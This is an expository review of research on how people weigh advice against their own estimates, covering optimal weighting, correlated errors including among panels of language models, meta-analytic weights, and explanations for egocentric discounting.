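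They also tested a mixed strategy in which the judge averages the two estimates unless one person seems more than three times as accurate, in squared error, in which case she uses that person's estimate alone. Weighting did better over a wide range, mainly because choosing the wrong person adds so much error. For example, a judge may think her squared error is a quarter of her advisor's when the two are equal. Under the mixed strategy, she keeps her own estimate and her error stays at 10. If she weights by the same mistaken belief, she gives the advice a weight of 0.2 and her error falls to 8.2. Averaging would have reduced it to 7.1.

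This analysis leaves out correlation between errors, which weakens the case for weighting over choosing. If the judge's error is 10, the advisor's is 5, and the correlation is 0.5, no blend improves on simply adopting the advice. The analysis also leaves out bias. Yaniv et al. (2012) note that averaging reduces random error but brings the judge close to the truth only if bias is small. If everyone on the street thinks houses sell for 20 less than they do, any weighted average of their estimates will also be 20 too low.

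### Several advisors

More advisors help most when their errors are independent. If k equally good advisors have the same error s, and each pair has an error correlation of r, the squared error of their average is

s² × (1 + (k − 1) r) / k

Dividing s² by this gives the number of independent advisors who would do equally well, k / (1 + (k − 1) r). Statisticians call it the effective sample size. With advisors whose individual error is 10, the average performs as follows:

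| Advisors | Error of the average, r = 0 | Error of the average, r = 0.4 | Effective number, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 6.3 | 2.5 |

A judge as good as each of nine independent advisors should give their average a weight of 0.9. If the advisors share errors with one another (r = 0.4) but not with her, their average is only about as accurate as that of two independent advisors, and its weight should fall to 0.68. Her own estimate deserves more weight in this case because it doesn't share their errors. Judges who saw two, four or eight opinions in *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* improved their accuracy substantially, though by less than they could have.

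### Panels of AI advisers

A judge can easily ask several language models for advice, and several researchers have measured how many independent opinions this provides. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each pair, the models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, compared with 1.96 for five of them.

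The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time. Kohli estimates that independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Across four datasets, more sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11 percent of the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent models, even with access to the correct answers.

Kohli stresses that the best single model matched or beat the panel, with 71.8 percent on this dataset and 84.2 percent against the panel's 77.7 percent on another. That comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because a judge would have had to know in advance that the best model was Qwen3-32B on the first dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The average model was right about 67.5 percent of the time on the first dataset, so the panel did beat a model picked at random. As before, the choice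 between averaging and choosing depends on whether the judge can identify the best source.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On its legal test, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

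Consulting models from different companies protects a judge less against shared errors than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random picks would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. A judge who consults several of the best models may therefore get redundant advice.

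Some of this correlation comes from the questions. Models that have nothing else in common can choose the same tempting wrong option, and in Kohli's data an unusual reading of the task would count as a shared error. The problem is greatest in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models on 568 forecasting questions. Spiro measures each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, coded 0 or 1. Two forecasters who both say 50 percent for every coin toss would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, although neither made a mistake. The 0.77 does show that averaging the three forecasts removes little error, but it is poor evidence that the models share flaws.

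Agreement is also weaker evidence when advisors' errors are correlated. If the two 60-percent advisors from the earlier example had an error correlation of 0.4, they would be right on 64 percent of the questions they agreed on, not 69 percent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) analyzes larger panels theoretically. With 14 independent advisors, each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but only 84.5 percent of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. A judge therefore has good reason to trust a narrow majority less than a wide one.

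Correlated errors mislead most when all the advisors agree. Kohli's nine models gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9 percent of them, whereas independent errors would imply 99.99 percent accuracy. A judge who treats such agreement as nearly certain to be right would be wrong about one time in eleven.

### The 50 percent benchmark

Researchers often treat a weight of 0.5 as correct and call anything lower egocentric discounting, which means giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews these experiments, argues that a weight of 0.5 is right only if the advice is exactly as reliable as the judge's own estimate. It adds that in many experiments, researchers neither calculate the right weight nor report enough for a reader to do so.

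The usual argument for a weight of 0.5 assumes equal skill and independent errors, but the errors don't need to be independent. If they are the same size, the formula gives 0.5 at any correlation below 1. Correlation then reduces how much the judge gains from averaging, but doesn't change the best weight. For instance, averaging two estimates with typical errors of 10 gives a typical error of 8.7 at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 7.1 if the errors are independent. When one person is more accurate than the other, correlation shifts the best weight further toward that person.

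There is a good argument for the 0.5 benchmark in one common design, where participants receive estimates from other participants. The best weight for Anna to give Ben's estimates and the best weight for Ben to give Anna's always add up to 1. So if everyone in a pool is equally likely to be judge or advisor, the best weights average exactly 0.5. An average of 0.3 in such a pool shows that people as a group take too little advice, but not that any particular judge does, since a judge who is better than her advisor should give the advice a weight below 0.5.

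The defence fails once the experimenter selects the advisor. If a judge has an error of 10 and an independent expert has an error of 2.5, the expert's advice deserves a weight of 0.94. A judge who gives it 0.5 meets the benchmark, but her error is 5.2 instead of the 2.4 she could have achieved. With a poor advisor, the benchmark fails in the other direction. If his error is 20 and the errors are independent, his advice deserves a weight of 0.2, so a judge who gives it 0.3 appears to discount it but is over-relying on it. In 2017, Schultze and colleagues gave participants estimates labelled as coming from a random number generator, which deserve no weight.

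The same objection applies to algorithms, which may be far more accurate than the judge on one task and worse on another. Researchers can avoid it by calculating the best weight from the errors of their judges and advisors, if they have enough questions with known answers. For questions without such answers, such as how trustworthy a face looks, researchers can measure how far judges moved toward the advice but can't determine whether they should have moved further.

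## How much weight people give to advice

The first studies to measure the weight of advice found averages well below 0.5. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the common range as 0.2 to 0.3, citing Harvey and Fischer, Soll and Larrick, and Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000).

*Advice taking when the stakes are high* (Løhre and Halkjelsvik, 2024) describes Yaniv and Kleinberger's first study as typical of the field. Undergraduates answered 15 questions about the dates of historical events, such as the discovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls, then saw another estimate for each question and answered again. They earned 12 shekels (about $3.60) for taking part and one more shekel for each estimate of better than average accuracy. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) reports that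 the 25 students gave the advice an average weight of 0.29.

The other two teams used quite different tasks, as Schultze and Chen note in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025). Harvey and Fischer's participants estimated the severity of disease outbreaks from several cues. Soll and Larrick's participants estimated the average salaries of graduates from American business schools. Because the tasks differ so much, the low weights are unlikely to be due to one particular set of questions.

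### The pooled average

Bailey and colleagues combined 346 average weights from 129 independent datasets, with 17,296 participants. The pooled weight was 0.39 (95 percent confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42), which is higher than the range from the founding studies but below 0.5. The estimate may be slightly too high, because researchers typically count a move away from the advice as a weight of zero.

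The narrow interval means that the overall average is precise, but the weights vary a great deal, and sampling error accounts for only 0.16 percent of that variation. If the true averages follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them fall between about 0.07 and 0.71, based on the variances that Bailey and colleagues report. The average weight was 0.16 in a sample of 37 people who estimated life expectancy in different countries, and 0.71 in a sample of 429 people who considered a car purchase.

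What the judges knew about the advisor explained some of this variation:

| How researchers described the advisor | Pooled weight | Weight after adjusting for missing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| High quality | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The 50 percent benchmark doesn't apply to an advisor who is better than the judge, so the weight of 0.48 for good advisors may be further from ideal than it looks. The ideal weight is 0.8 for an independent advisor with half the judge's error and 0.2 for one with twice the judge's error. People rightly give better advisors more weight, but if the advisors are described accurately, people may still give good advice too little weight and bad advice too much.

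It is less clear whether people distinguish a poor advisor from one they know nothing about. In a regression that also accounted for the type of question and any reward for accuracy, Bailey and colleagues found a significant difference between low and neutral quality (p = 0.037). Yet their discussion says that the two did not differ, and attributes this to risk aversion, with people fearing bad advice from an average advisor more than they value the chance of good advice. The regression gives little support to the claim of no difference, although the difference it found is modest and the estimate for poor advisors is based on only 38 of the 346 weights.

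They also conclude that only the perceived quality of the advisor, and not the actual accuracy of the advice, had a unique effect on the weight people gave the advice. But they left accuracy out of the regression because they could code it for only 35 percent of the weights. Accuracy did predict weight when they analysed it alone, so it is still unclear whether accuracy has a unique effect.

With neutral advisors, people moved 35 percent of the way to the advice when the question had a definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55 percent when the answer was subjective or uncertain, such as a rating or a sales forecast. They may see other people's opinions as more relevant when the answer depends on opinion, or they may feel less sure of themselves.

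The last column of the table adjusts for possible publication bias. Without such bias, the results of small studies should scatter evenly around the average, but small studies that found low weights on advice seem to be missing. A standard test for this asymmetry was significant across all the datasets (p = 0.012), though not within any of the three quality levels. The adjustment adds hypothetical studies until the scatter is even, which roughly halves the gap between good and neutral advisors. The adjusted figures aren't necessarily better, because uneven scatter can have other causes. For instance, the smaller studies may have used tasks on which people take more advice.

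Bailey and colleagues found that age, gender and the individualism of a country's culture had no effect on how much weight people gave to advice. The age finding applies mainly to adults under 65, since only one of the studies included older people. In that study, which asked about rental prices, a group with an average age of about 72 gave advice a weight of 0.58, compared with 0.43 for students.

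### Decline, adopt or compromise

When the average weight is 0.39, very few answers may actually move about two fifths of the way to the advice. Soll and Larrick noticed that weights tend to cluster at 0, where judges decline the advice, at 1, where they adopt it, and around 0.5, where they split the difference. Løhre and Halkjelsvik report that in Soll and Larrick's studies and three others, people declined the advice between 25 and 60 percent of the time and adopted it between 2 and 13 percent. With so many zeros, the average can be low even if most people who compromise weight the two estimates about equally.

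Himmelstein proposed a model in 2022 that separates these responses. In the first stage, the judge declines, adopts or compromises. In the second stage, which she reaches only if she compromises, she decides how far to move. If d is the probability that she declines, a the probability that she adopts, and m her average weight when she compromises, then

average weight = a + (1 − d − a) × m

Suppose the house buyer hears estimates from a stranger on some days and from an estate agent on others. The table shows how she treats the stranger, and two ways in which she might treat the agent:

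| Advisor | Decline | Adopt | Compromise | Weight when compromising | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Agent, first version | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Agent, second version | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Her average weight rises from 0.35 to 0.45 in both versions. In the first, she dismisses the agent less often but compromises as before. In the second, she dismisses the agent just as often but moves further when she listens. Someone who wanted her to make better use of the agent would need to know which change had happened, and couldn't work that out from the average.

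Himmelstein and Budescu fit the model to data with two regressions. The first estimates the odds of declining or adopting the advice rather than compromising, and the second estimates the weight that judges give the advice when they compromise. With the stranger, for example, the buyer's odds of declining rather than compromising are 40 to 50, or 0.8. Anything the researcher varied, such as the advisor's competence, can affect each stage separately. The second stage also measures how consistent a judge's weights are. Two judges may both average a weight of 0.50 when they compromise, even though one always lands near the midpoint and the other lands anywhere between the two estimates.

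When Himmelstein and Budescu applied the model to an earlier experiment on distances between European capitals, they found that advice close to the judge's own estimate had low weight because of judges who declined it. They attributed egocentric discounting in that experiment mainly to the second stage, where people who compromised favoured their own estimates.

They call the first stage a low-effort decision and the second a high-effort one. This is plausible, but the weights can't establish it, because a judge has a weight of 0 whether she thinks for ten minutes and then keeps her estimate or never looks at the advice. In the model, a judge also counts as declining the advice if it slightly persuaded her but she rounded her answer back to her original estimate.

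*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 conference abstract by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, applies the model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. The findings are provisional because the abstract gives no percentages for the three responses. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But studies and individuals differed widely, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

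Compromise can be the most common response even though 0 is the most common weight, because compromise covers every weight between 0 and 1, while declining the advice always gives a weight of 0. This happens, for example, when 40 percent of answers have a weight of exactly 0 and 50 percent are spread across weights from 0.1 to 0.9.

People often choose not to average advice with their own estimates, even though they are able to. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports an experiment in which participants often ignored advice when they revised their own estimates, but averaged when they combined other people's estimates. They received identical feedback about past accuracy in both cases.

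### Advice on a game show

Most of this evidence comes from people who had little to gain and never met their advisors. Judges dealt with advisors through a computer in 111 of the 129 datasets that Bailey and colleagues pooled, and met them face to face in only two.

Løhre and Halkjelsvik used a very different setting, the Norwegian television game show *Alle mot 1* ("All against 1"), in which a contestant can win up to 100,000 kroner, or about $10,000. The answers are numbers that nobody is likely to know, such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours. A contestant wins a round by getting closer to the correct answer than the average of the viewers who answer through an app. Contestants can ask for advice once from friends or family, once from celebrities in the studio, and once as the average answer from their home town. As in a standard trial, they give an initial estimate first.

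Over five seasons, 49 contestants gave advice an average weight of 0.58 (95 percent interval 0.52 to 0.64), which is more than they gave their own estimates. They adopted the advice outright 22 percent of the time and declined it 12 percent of the time, whereas people in laboratory studies usually decline advice more often than they adopt it outright. Another 22 percent of the weights were close to 0.5.

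There is little evidence that the money explains the high weight contestants gave to advice. Contestants did save their advice for the later, more valuable rounds. In the final round, however, the correlation between the amount at stake, which ranged from 3,000 to 90,000 kroner, and the weight of advice was almost exactly zero, though with so few contestants its interval ran from −0.31 to 0.32. High weights can also occur without high stakes. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite an experiment in which general practitioners estimated the risk of cancer in hypothetical patients and gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.54.

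The show differs from the laboratory in several other ways. The contestants were on television, often with their advisors in the same room, and the producers had picked people who would enjoy that. The contestants also chose when to ask for advice. This choice probably matters least, because the weight they gave to advice was no higher in the early rounds, when they were free to ask or not (0.54), than in the last two, when most had to use up what they had saved (0.59). The show is good evidence that people don't always favour their own estimates, but the reason can't be isolated from it.

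### China and Germany

Bailey and colleagues found no effect of individualism, but the studies they compared used different questions, rewards and advisors. Schultze and Chen argue that this variation could hide a real cultural difference. They know of only one earlier published experiment that compared countries directly. In that experiment, Japanese students took more advice than French students, mainly because they adopted it outright more often. But the questions included the years when the Empire State Building was finished and Marilyn Monroe died. The Japanese students' initial estimates were much less accurate, so they may just have needed more help.

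To avoid this problem, Schultze and Chen designed a task that requires almost no local knowledge. Participants play meteorologists who estimate a region's annual rainfall from several imperfect measurements. They then see the estimate of a simulated colleague who has averaged separate measurements of the same quality. Since participants know how many measurements each person has, the best weight on the advice is easy to calculate. It is 0.5 if both have three measurements, and 6/9, or 0.67, if the participant has three and the colleague has six.

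In a first study, 83 German students gave advice an average weight of 0.44 when they and their advisor had the same number of measurements. This is better evidence of egocentric discounting than most general knowledge experiments provide, because the correct weight here was 0.5. Students who had no measurements and had only guessed still gave an informed advisor a weight of 0.89 instead of 1. Those with measurements gave a weight of 0.08 to an advisor they knew was guessing.

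In the second study, 149 German and 142 Chinese students saw identical measurements and advice. The Chinese students gave the advice an average weight of 0.44 and the Germans 0.37, both below the correct average of 0.5. The Germans most often ignored the advice, while the Chinese most often averaged it with their own estimate.

Both groups responded too weakly to the number of measurements, and the Chinese students, though they took more advice, responded less than the Germans. When the advisor had six measurements instead of three, the best weight on the advice rose by about 17 percentage points, but the Germans raised theirs by only 9 and the Chinese by 5. When the judges themselves had six instead of three, the best weight fell by 17 points. The Germans lowered theirs by 4, and the Chinese showed no detectable change.

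A comparison of only two countries can't easily show whether culture explains the difference. The Chinese students were also about five years younger on average, and Schultze and Chen did not preregister their analyses. But this evidence is more informative than the meta-analysis's null result because all participants answered the same questions.

### How much accuracy judges gain

The benefit of advice depends on the mix of responses as well as the average weight. Suppose judge and advisor both have a typical error of 10 and their errors are independent. A judge who gives the advice a weight of 0.35 every time has an error of 7.4, close to the 7.1 she would get by averaging. The buyer in the earlier table also gave the stranger's advice an average weight of 0.35, but she declined it 40 percent of the time, adopted it 10 percent of the time and averaged otherwise. If she can't tell which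 estimate is better on a given house, her error is 8.7. Choosing one estimate half the time adds much more to her error than the low average weight does. *Seeking advice* makes the more general point that people combine their own estimates with advice only some of the time, and so miss part of the benefit.

Judges lose more accuracy by underweighting advice when they have several advisors. Yaniv et al. report that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether they see two, four or eight opinions. If the advisors are independent and as accurate as the judge, the total weight should rise from 0.67 for two opinions to 0.80 for four and 0.89 for eight.

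On the game show, contestants gained almost nothing from advice, even though they took plenty of it. Løhre and Halkjelsvik compared what the contestants did with three simple rules:

| Weight given to advice | Average error (percent of the answer scale) | Advised rounds won | Average winnings (kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the contestants chose | 22 | 58 | 21,000 |
| Always 0 | 22 | 59 | 19,600 |
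| Always 0.5 | 21 | 61 | 20,000 |
| Always 1 | 22 | 54 | 22,200 |

The differences in winnings are well within the margin of error. Averaging the contestant's estimate with the advice could hardly help, because the two fell on opposite sides of the true value only 20 percent of the time.

These comparisons look only at the question on which the judge received advice. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, asked whether advice on one question also improves the judge's initial estimates on later ones. In their first experiment, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. After ten practice questions without advice, they answered twenty more, either with no advice, with advice from one earlier participant throughout, or with advice from a different participant each time. The table gives the average error as a percentage of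 the true distance:

| Group | Initial estimates, practice | Initial estimates, later questions | Final estimates, later questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 65 | 70 | 71 |
| Same advisor | 60 | 49 | 44 |
| Different advisors | 66 | 46 | 41 |

By the end, the students with advice had an average error 28 percentage points lower than those without. Only 5 of those points came from moving toward the advice on each question. The other 23 came from more accurate initial estimates, so Schultze and colleagues attribute 83 percent of the benefit to learning. They think the advice gave students a sense of scale. Someone whose distance estimates are always far above the advisor's can conclude that she should guess lower.

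In the second experiment, students estimated the weights of household objects with advice from the best, the middle or the worst of 61 earlier participants. The average error of their initial estimates was 199 percent without advice, 84 percent with the best advisor and 120 percent with the middle one. With the worst advisor it was 235 percent, which was not significantly different from having no advice. The third experiment used distances again and compared the best and worst of 76 advisors. Students learned from the best advisor even when nobody told them how good the advisor was, and learning again accounted for about three quarters of the benefit.

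The exact shares may be misleading, partly because weighting came after learning and could only reduce the error that learning had left. A judge who had learned nothing would have had more to gain from moving toward the advice. The averages also depend heavily on a few people with wild estimates, who benefit most from a sense of scale. In the first experiment, initial estimates improved for 64 percent of the students who received advice, but also for 55 percent of those who did not. The gap was larger in the third experiment, where 84 percent of students improved with the best advisor and 55 percent with the worst.

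If people do learn this way, the weight of advice understates how much an advisor influences them. Suppose the house buyer notices that her friend's estimates are usually well above hers. For the next house she would once have said 200, but now she starts at 240. Her friend says 260, and she finishes at 246. Her weight of advice is 0.30, the same as before, but her friend has moved her 46 of the 60 between the 200 she would once have said and his 260.

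## Why people hold to their own estimates

The students in the rainfall task favoured their own estimates even though they knew that their simulated colleague's measurements were as good as theirs. Psychologists have several explanations for this habit, and each suggests a different remedy. If the house buyer discounts her friend's estimate because she can't see his reasons, he should explain them, but if she thinks she is the better judge of prices, she needs a record of her past errors.

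### Access to reasons

Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed the most influential explanation, which is that people know the reasons for their own estimates but not for their advisor's. A house buyer who estimates £200,000 knows that the roof is old and that a similar house sold for about that much last spring, but her friend has given her only a number. To an outsider the two opinions are on an equal footing, as *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* puts it, but the judge can find more support for her own and so gives it more weight.

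If people discount advice because of the reasons they have in mind, giving them other reasons should change how much weight they give it. *Context of advice* reports that judges in a 2017 experiment by Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt discounted advice less after thinking of reasons why it might be correct, and more after thinking of reasons why it might be wrong. But reasons could affect how much people discount advice without being the cause of discounting.

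The explanation also leads to a riskier prediction, that judges will favour the estimate they have reasons for even if they think it is someone else's. Trouche and colleagues tested this in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. In their first experiment, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers beside another participant's and could revise it. On one question, the labels showing whose answer was whose were swapped. Someone who had answered 65, for instance, read that she had answered 76 and that another participant had answered 65.

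A participant who answered 65 might be told that her answer was 76 and that 65 was someone else's advice. If she relies on her original reasons, she should finish closer to 65 than to 76, which would mean giving the supposed advice a weight above 0.5. The average weight was 0.39, which would move her from 76 only to about 72. People favoured an arbitrary number over their own answer because they believed the number was theirs.

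| Experiment | Weight of real advice | Weight of the judge's own answer, labelled as advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An arbitrary number labelled as the judge's answer | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2. The judge's answer about another country labelled as her answer | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3. As in 2, with both numbers lowered by 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4. Swapped labels, with instructions to answer quickly | 0.16 | 0.22 |

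These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that judges rely on the reasons that led them to their estimates. But a person who is told that her estimate was 76 may quickly think of reasons for 76. The fourth experiment was meant to leave no time for that, and people discounted advice just as much. The test is weak, though, because they took 5.4 seconds per answer, only slightly less than the earlier 6.3. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that people who took longer did not discount advice more.

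The original reasons may still have had some influence. In the first three experiments, people gave more weight to their own disguised answers than to real advice. Trouche and colleagues suggest that this is because people tend to believe what they have seen before, but half-remembered reasons would have the same effect. The researchers also excluded the 16 to 32 percent of participants who said they had noticed the swap, and people with clear reasons for an answer are probably the most likely to notice when it changes. The experiments show that people can discount advice without having reasons for their own view, but not that reasons are irrelevant when people have them. Trouche and colleagues accept that reasons may add to a more basic bias.

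In another experiment, by Soll and Mannes, judges discounted advice just as much when they could no longer see the cues on which they had based their estimates. This also counts against the explanation that people favor their own estimates because they know the reasons behind them, although judges may remember their reasons after the cues are gone.

### Anchoring and the blindfold studies

Anchoring is the tendency of a number, even an irrelevant one, to pull later estimates toward it. The buyer's initial estimate of 200 might pull her final estimate toward it, whatever she thinks of her friend. If so, we would expect her to discount his advice less when nobody asks for her own estimate first.

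In the first of three studies in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012), 67 students estimated the calories in 20 foods and earned a bonus for each answer within 15 percent of the truth. Students in the "full-view" group read the name of the food, gave an initial estimate, saw five estimates drawn at random from those of earlier participants, and answered again. In the "blindfold" group, a letter replaced the name, as in "one serving of K", so students could not form their own opinion. They answered after seeing six estimates from people who had known the food.

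The second study, with 89 students, was the same except that the full-view group gave no initial estimates. In the third, with 92 participants, both groups saw five estimates. The blindfolded participants learned the name of the food after answering and could then revise their answers.

| Study and group | Average error (calories) | Distance from the average of the estimates | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
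| 1, full view | 76.2 | 53.8 | 56% |
| 1, blindfold | 66.0 | 37.9 | 47% |
| 2, full view | 76.0 | 69.4 | 56% |
| 2, blindfold | 66.1 | 43.4 | 48% |
| 3, full view | 78.2 | 69.4 | 58% |
| 3, blindfold, before learning the food | 63.9 | 36.2 | 44% |
| 3, blindfold, after learning the food | 66.2 | 58.3 | 60% |

Blindfolded people weighted the estimates more evenly than full-view people and were more accurate but less confident. In the first study, full-view students kept their initial estimate 52.5 percent of the time, while blindfolded students chose the estimate at the top of their list 12.3 percent of the time. Advice reduced the full-view students' error from its initial 91.2, but their final estimates, made with six opinions, were still slightly less accurate than the average of two random estimates, which had an error of 74.1. Even the blindfolded students were much less accurate than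 a simple average of all six estimates, which had an error of about 55.

The second study is the best test of anchoring. Full-view students who had never stated an initial estimate did no better than those who had, so discounting doesn't depend on writing down a number. In the third study, people first gave estimates based entirely on advice. Anchoring would have kept them close to those estimates after they learned what the food was, but they changed about 80 percent of their answers, and their estimates before and after differed by 56 calories on average. The changes did not make them more accurate, but their confidence rose from 44 to 60 percent.

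These studies can't rule out anchoring on an estimate that the student has in mind but never states. *Context of advice* argues that Harvey and Harries had already ruled this out in 2004. They asked judges to combine four forecasts, one of which was either the judge's own or someone else's and could be labelled as either. According to *Context of advice*, judges gave extra weight to the forecast labelled as their own, whoever had made it. But Trouche and colleagues describe the same results as showing that judges gave a forecast extra weight if it really was their own or was merely labelled that way. On that reading, people's own forecasts influenced them even when labelled as someone else's, so anchoring could have played some part.

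Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think their results favour the explanation based on access to reasons. But hiding the food removes the judge's estimate, any belief that she knows more about that food, and any attachment to her own answer, as well as her reasons, so nearly every explanation predicts that she will weight the estimates more evenly. The studies do show that people can combine other people's numbers reasonably well when they have no opinion to defend. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel add that suspending judgment makes less sense for a judge who knows more than her advisors.

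### Superiority and ownership

People may also discount advice because they think they are better at the task than their advisor. Under this explanation, judges weight the two estimates sensibly given their beliefs, but they overestimate their own ability.

Soll and Mannes tested whether overconfidence explains why people discount advice. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, they asked judges to rate their own ability and the advisor's. According to Trouche and colleagues, the judges did overrate themselves, but they gave advice too little weight even after allowing for that, so overconfidence explains at most part of the discounting. Trouche and colleagues also found that people with more accurate estimates gave advice no less weight. This is weaker evidence against the explanation, because people's accuracy is only a rough guide to how good they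 think they are.

The rest of the effect could arise because people prefer an estimate simply because it is their own. This would explain why people in the swapped-label experiments favoured a number they had never given. It also fits Soll and Mannes's earlier finding that people average other people's estimates but often ignore advice when one of the estimates is theirs. But it comes close to restating the puzzle, because it doesn't explain why ownership should matter.

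One suggestion is that people dislike wasting the effort they put into an answer. *Context of advice* cites a 2018 experiment in which Ronayne and Sgroi let participants enter a reward lottery with another participant's results instead of their own. Many kept their own results even when the other person's were plainly better. If effort is the cause, people should discount advice more after working harder on an estimate. Nobody seems to have tested this, perhaps because questions that take more work also tend to make people less confident.

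People's attachment to their own estimates isn't very firm, whatever its source. *Context of advice* also describes experiments in which Liberman and colleagues (2012) asked pairs of people to agree on a joint estimate before each gave a final answer alone. The final answers stayed close to the joint figure, and the discounting disappeared. If participants were simply loyal to their first number, they would have gone back to it. They may have come to see the joint figure as partly theirs.

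### The advisor's viewpoint

Judges might also discount advice because they overlook what only the advisor can see. If so, showing them the advisor's viewpoint should make them discount it less. Kumar, Tham and Steyvers tested this in *Seeing Things Differently* (2025) with pictures of jars that held cylinders, disks or spheres. Some camera angles made the objects much easier to count. Cylinders were easiest from above, for instance, and disks from the side.

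In a preliminary experiment, 200 people chose which of two viewing angles would give a better estimate. They chose the angles that had produced smaller errors in another group, so people can tell when someone else has the better view. In the main experiment, 275 participants estimated the number of objects in a jar. They then saw an empty jar from an advisor's angle, along with the advisor's estimate, and could revise their own.

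Participants gave the advice more weight when the advisor had a better view than they did. For disks and spheres, a model that compared the two views predicted the weights far better than a model based on either view alone. For cylinders, it was only modestly better than a model based on the participant's own view. When the advisor was described as human, the average weight was only 0.38 or 0.39 for each shape. Kumar and colleagues told 75 of the participants that the advice came from an AI, although it too came from people, and this group gave it average weights of 0.46 to 0.49. Access to reasons doesn't readily explain the difference, because neither group could see how the advisor had reached the estimate.

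Kumar and colleagues report that participants gave advice less than the ideal weight whether they or the advisor had the better view, but the benchmark for the ideal is rough. For each answer, they calculated the weight that would have led exactly to the truth, limited it to between 0 and 1, and averaged the results. This pulls the benchmark toward 0.5. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the method gives about 0.66 instead of 0.80 for an advisor with half the judge's error, and 0.34 instead of 0.20 for one with twice the judge's error. Participants therefore probably underweighted advisors with the better view by more than the comparison shows, and may have underweighted those with the worse view by much less, or not at all.

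Asking judges to predict the advisor's answer might reduce the bias more than showing them the advisor's view. Kumar and colleagues cite another experiment by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which making this prediction reduced the bias, but caution that the effect may fade.

### Prudence

The explanations so far concern the judge's thinking, but Jaquiery, in *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, asks when discounting advice would be a good policy. Outside the laboratory, advice carries risks that one's own opinion does not. A colleague who advises against applying for a promotion may want the job herself. A friend who recommends a holiday destination has probably spent less time thinking about it than the person going. Even careful, honest advice can be misunderstood.

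Jaquiery simulated the evolution of a population facing these risks. Each generation had 1,000 agents, and each agent made 60 decisions by blending its own estimate with another agent's advice. Agents that made smaller errors were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring inherited their weight on advice, occasionally with a small change. The agents were equally able on average and could not tell good advisors from bad ones, so without any added risk the best weight on advice was 0.5.

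After 100 generations, the agents had evolved to discount advice in all three versions of the simulation. In the first, advisors occasionally gave an extreme answer on the wrong side of the truth. In the second, advice was noisier than the agent's own estimate, and about 30 percent more noise was enough to lower the weight on advice to the 0.2 to 0.3 found in early laboratory studies. In the third, all agents were honest and equally able, but about half expressed more confidence than the rest. Agents that misread an advisor's confidence gave the advice too much or too little weight, so relying on advice slightly less was safer.

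In simulations with misleading advice, Jaquiery reports that weights of 0.2 to 0.3 evolved when only 0.6 to 0.9 percent of advice was bad, a rate at which most agents would never receive any. This is hard to reconcile with the set-up as described. The typical error of bad advice is at most about four times the usual one. If 1 percent of advice is that bad, the formula for the optimal weight still gives about 0.47. For the optimal weight to fall to 0.25, about one piece of advice in seven would have to be that bad. The simulation also scored agents on absolute error, not squared error, which should make rare large errors matter even less. The result does show that the risk of bad advice favours some discounting, but the reported rates are doubtful evidence that a very small risk justifies a lot of it.

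Jaquiery then tested whether people respond to these risks. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, participants estimated the dates of events with help from two advisors. They read that one would give the best advice possible and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them, but both advisors' estimates came from the same distribution. Participants rated the honesty of each estimate before giving a final answer. When they rated an estimate as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the supposedly honest advisor and 0.48 if it came from the other. The analysis included only 17 people, but an earlier experiment with the same design had produced the same results.

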